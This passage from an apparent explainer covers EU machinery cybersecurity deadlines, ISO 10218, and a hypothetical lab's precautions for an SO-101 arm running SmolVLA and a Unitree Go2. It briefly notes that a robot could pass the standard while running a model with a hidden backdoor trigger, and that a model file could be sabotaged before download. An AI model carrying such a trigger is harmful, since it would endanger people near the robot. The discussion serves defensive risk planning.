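Machine makers have asked to delay the cybersecurity requirements until December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties begin. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argued that the technical standards would arrive too late and that companies would have to comply twice. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports an estimate, supplied by the companies that would pay, that compliance costs more than €1 million per machine platform. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)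 opposed the delay, arguing in part that the danger from remote access was not new.

Regulation 2026/1744, a law adopted in 2026 to simplify the EU's AI rules, didn't grant the delay. According to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper, only Article 3 of that law changes the Machinery Regulation, and the text of Article 3 in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* doesn't postpone the cybersecurity requirements. EUROGIP's explainer on the change, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, also still gives the date as January 20.

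Under Article 3, most of the AI Act's high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to AI in machines. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2, 2028. The Social Europe opinion article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that this leaves safety-critical AI without binding rules of its own for two years. In the meantime, makers can follow the AI Act's technical standards voluntarily, and they still have a general duty to sell safe machines.

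ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, sets the 0.25 m/s reduced-speed limit for manual control used in the calculation above. The 2025 edition added a requirement that robot makers, and the companies that install robots, consider whether an attack could create a physical hazard and, if so, protect against it. Factories often assign security and safety to different people, but a changed speed limit is both a security breach and a safety failure. The standard is written for industrial robots, so it offers little direct help to someone with an SO-101 on a desk. It also doesn't test models for backdoors, so a robot could meet it while running a model with a hidden trigger.

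### One small laboratory's choice

A hypothetical university laboratory uses an SO-101 with SmolVLA to sort empty plastic vials, and a Unitree Go2 for research on walking. It has no security staff and a small budget.

For the arm, the laboratory downloads one revision of SmolVLA from Hugging Face's own account, records its hash and fine-tunes it only on demonstrations recorded in the room. It runs the model on the computer beside the arm and never starts LeRobot's model server. That computer holds no passwords for other systems. A safety-rated controller would probably cost more than the arm, so the laboratory uses a power supply that can't deliver enough current for the arm to push hard, and keeps a switch within reach. It clamps the arm where it can't touch anything sharp.

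The robot dog needs more isolation. The laboratory gives it a separate network with no outbound access, uses it inside a low fence and removes the battery after each session. Once a month, someone checks for new security notices and updates the dog if there is a reason to. The laboratory doesn't take it into rooms where other groups do confidential work.

Several risks remain. If someone sabotaged SmolVLA before the laboratory downloaded it, the recorded hash will only confirm that the sabotaged file hasn't changed. A person in the corridor could attack the robot dog over Bluetooth during a session, and Unitree could sign a harmful update that the laboratory installs in good faith.

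The laboratory can accept these risks while the vials are empty and the dog stays behind its fence. If the vials later held acid, the laboratory would need a sealed enclosure or a different machine, because none of its precautions stops the gripper from opening.
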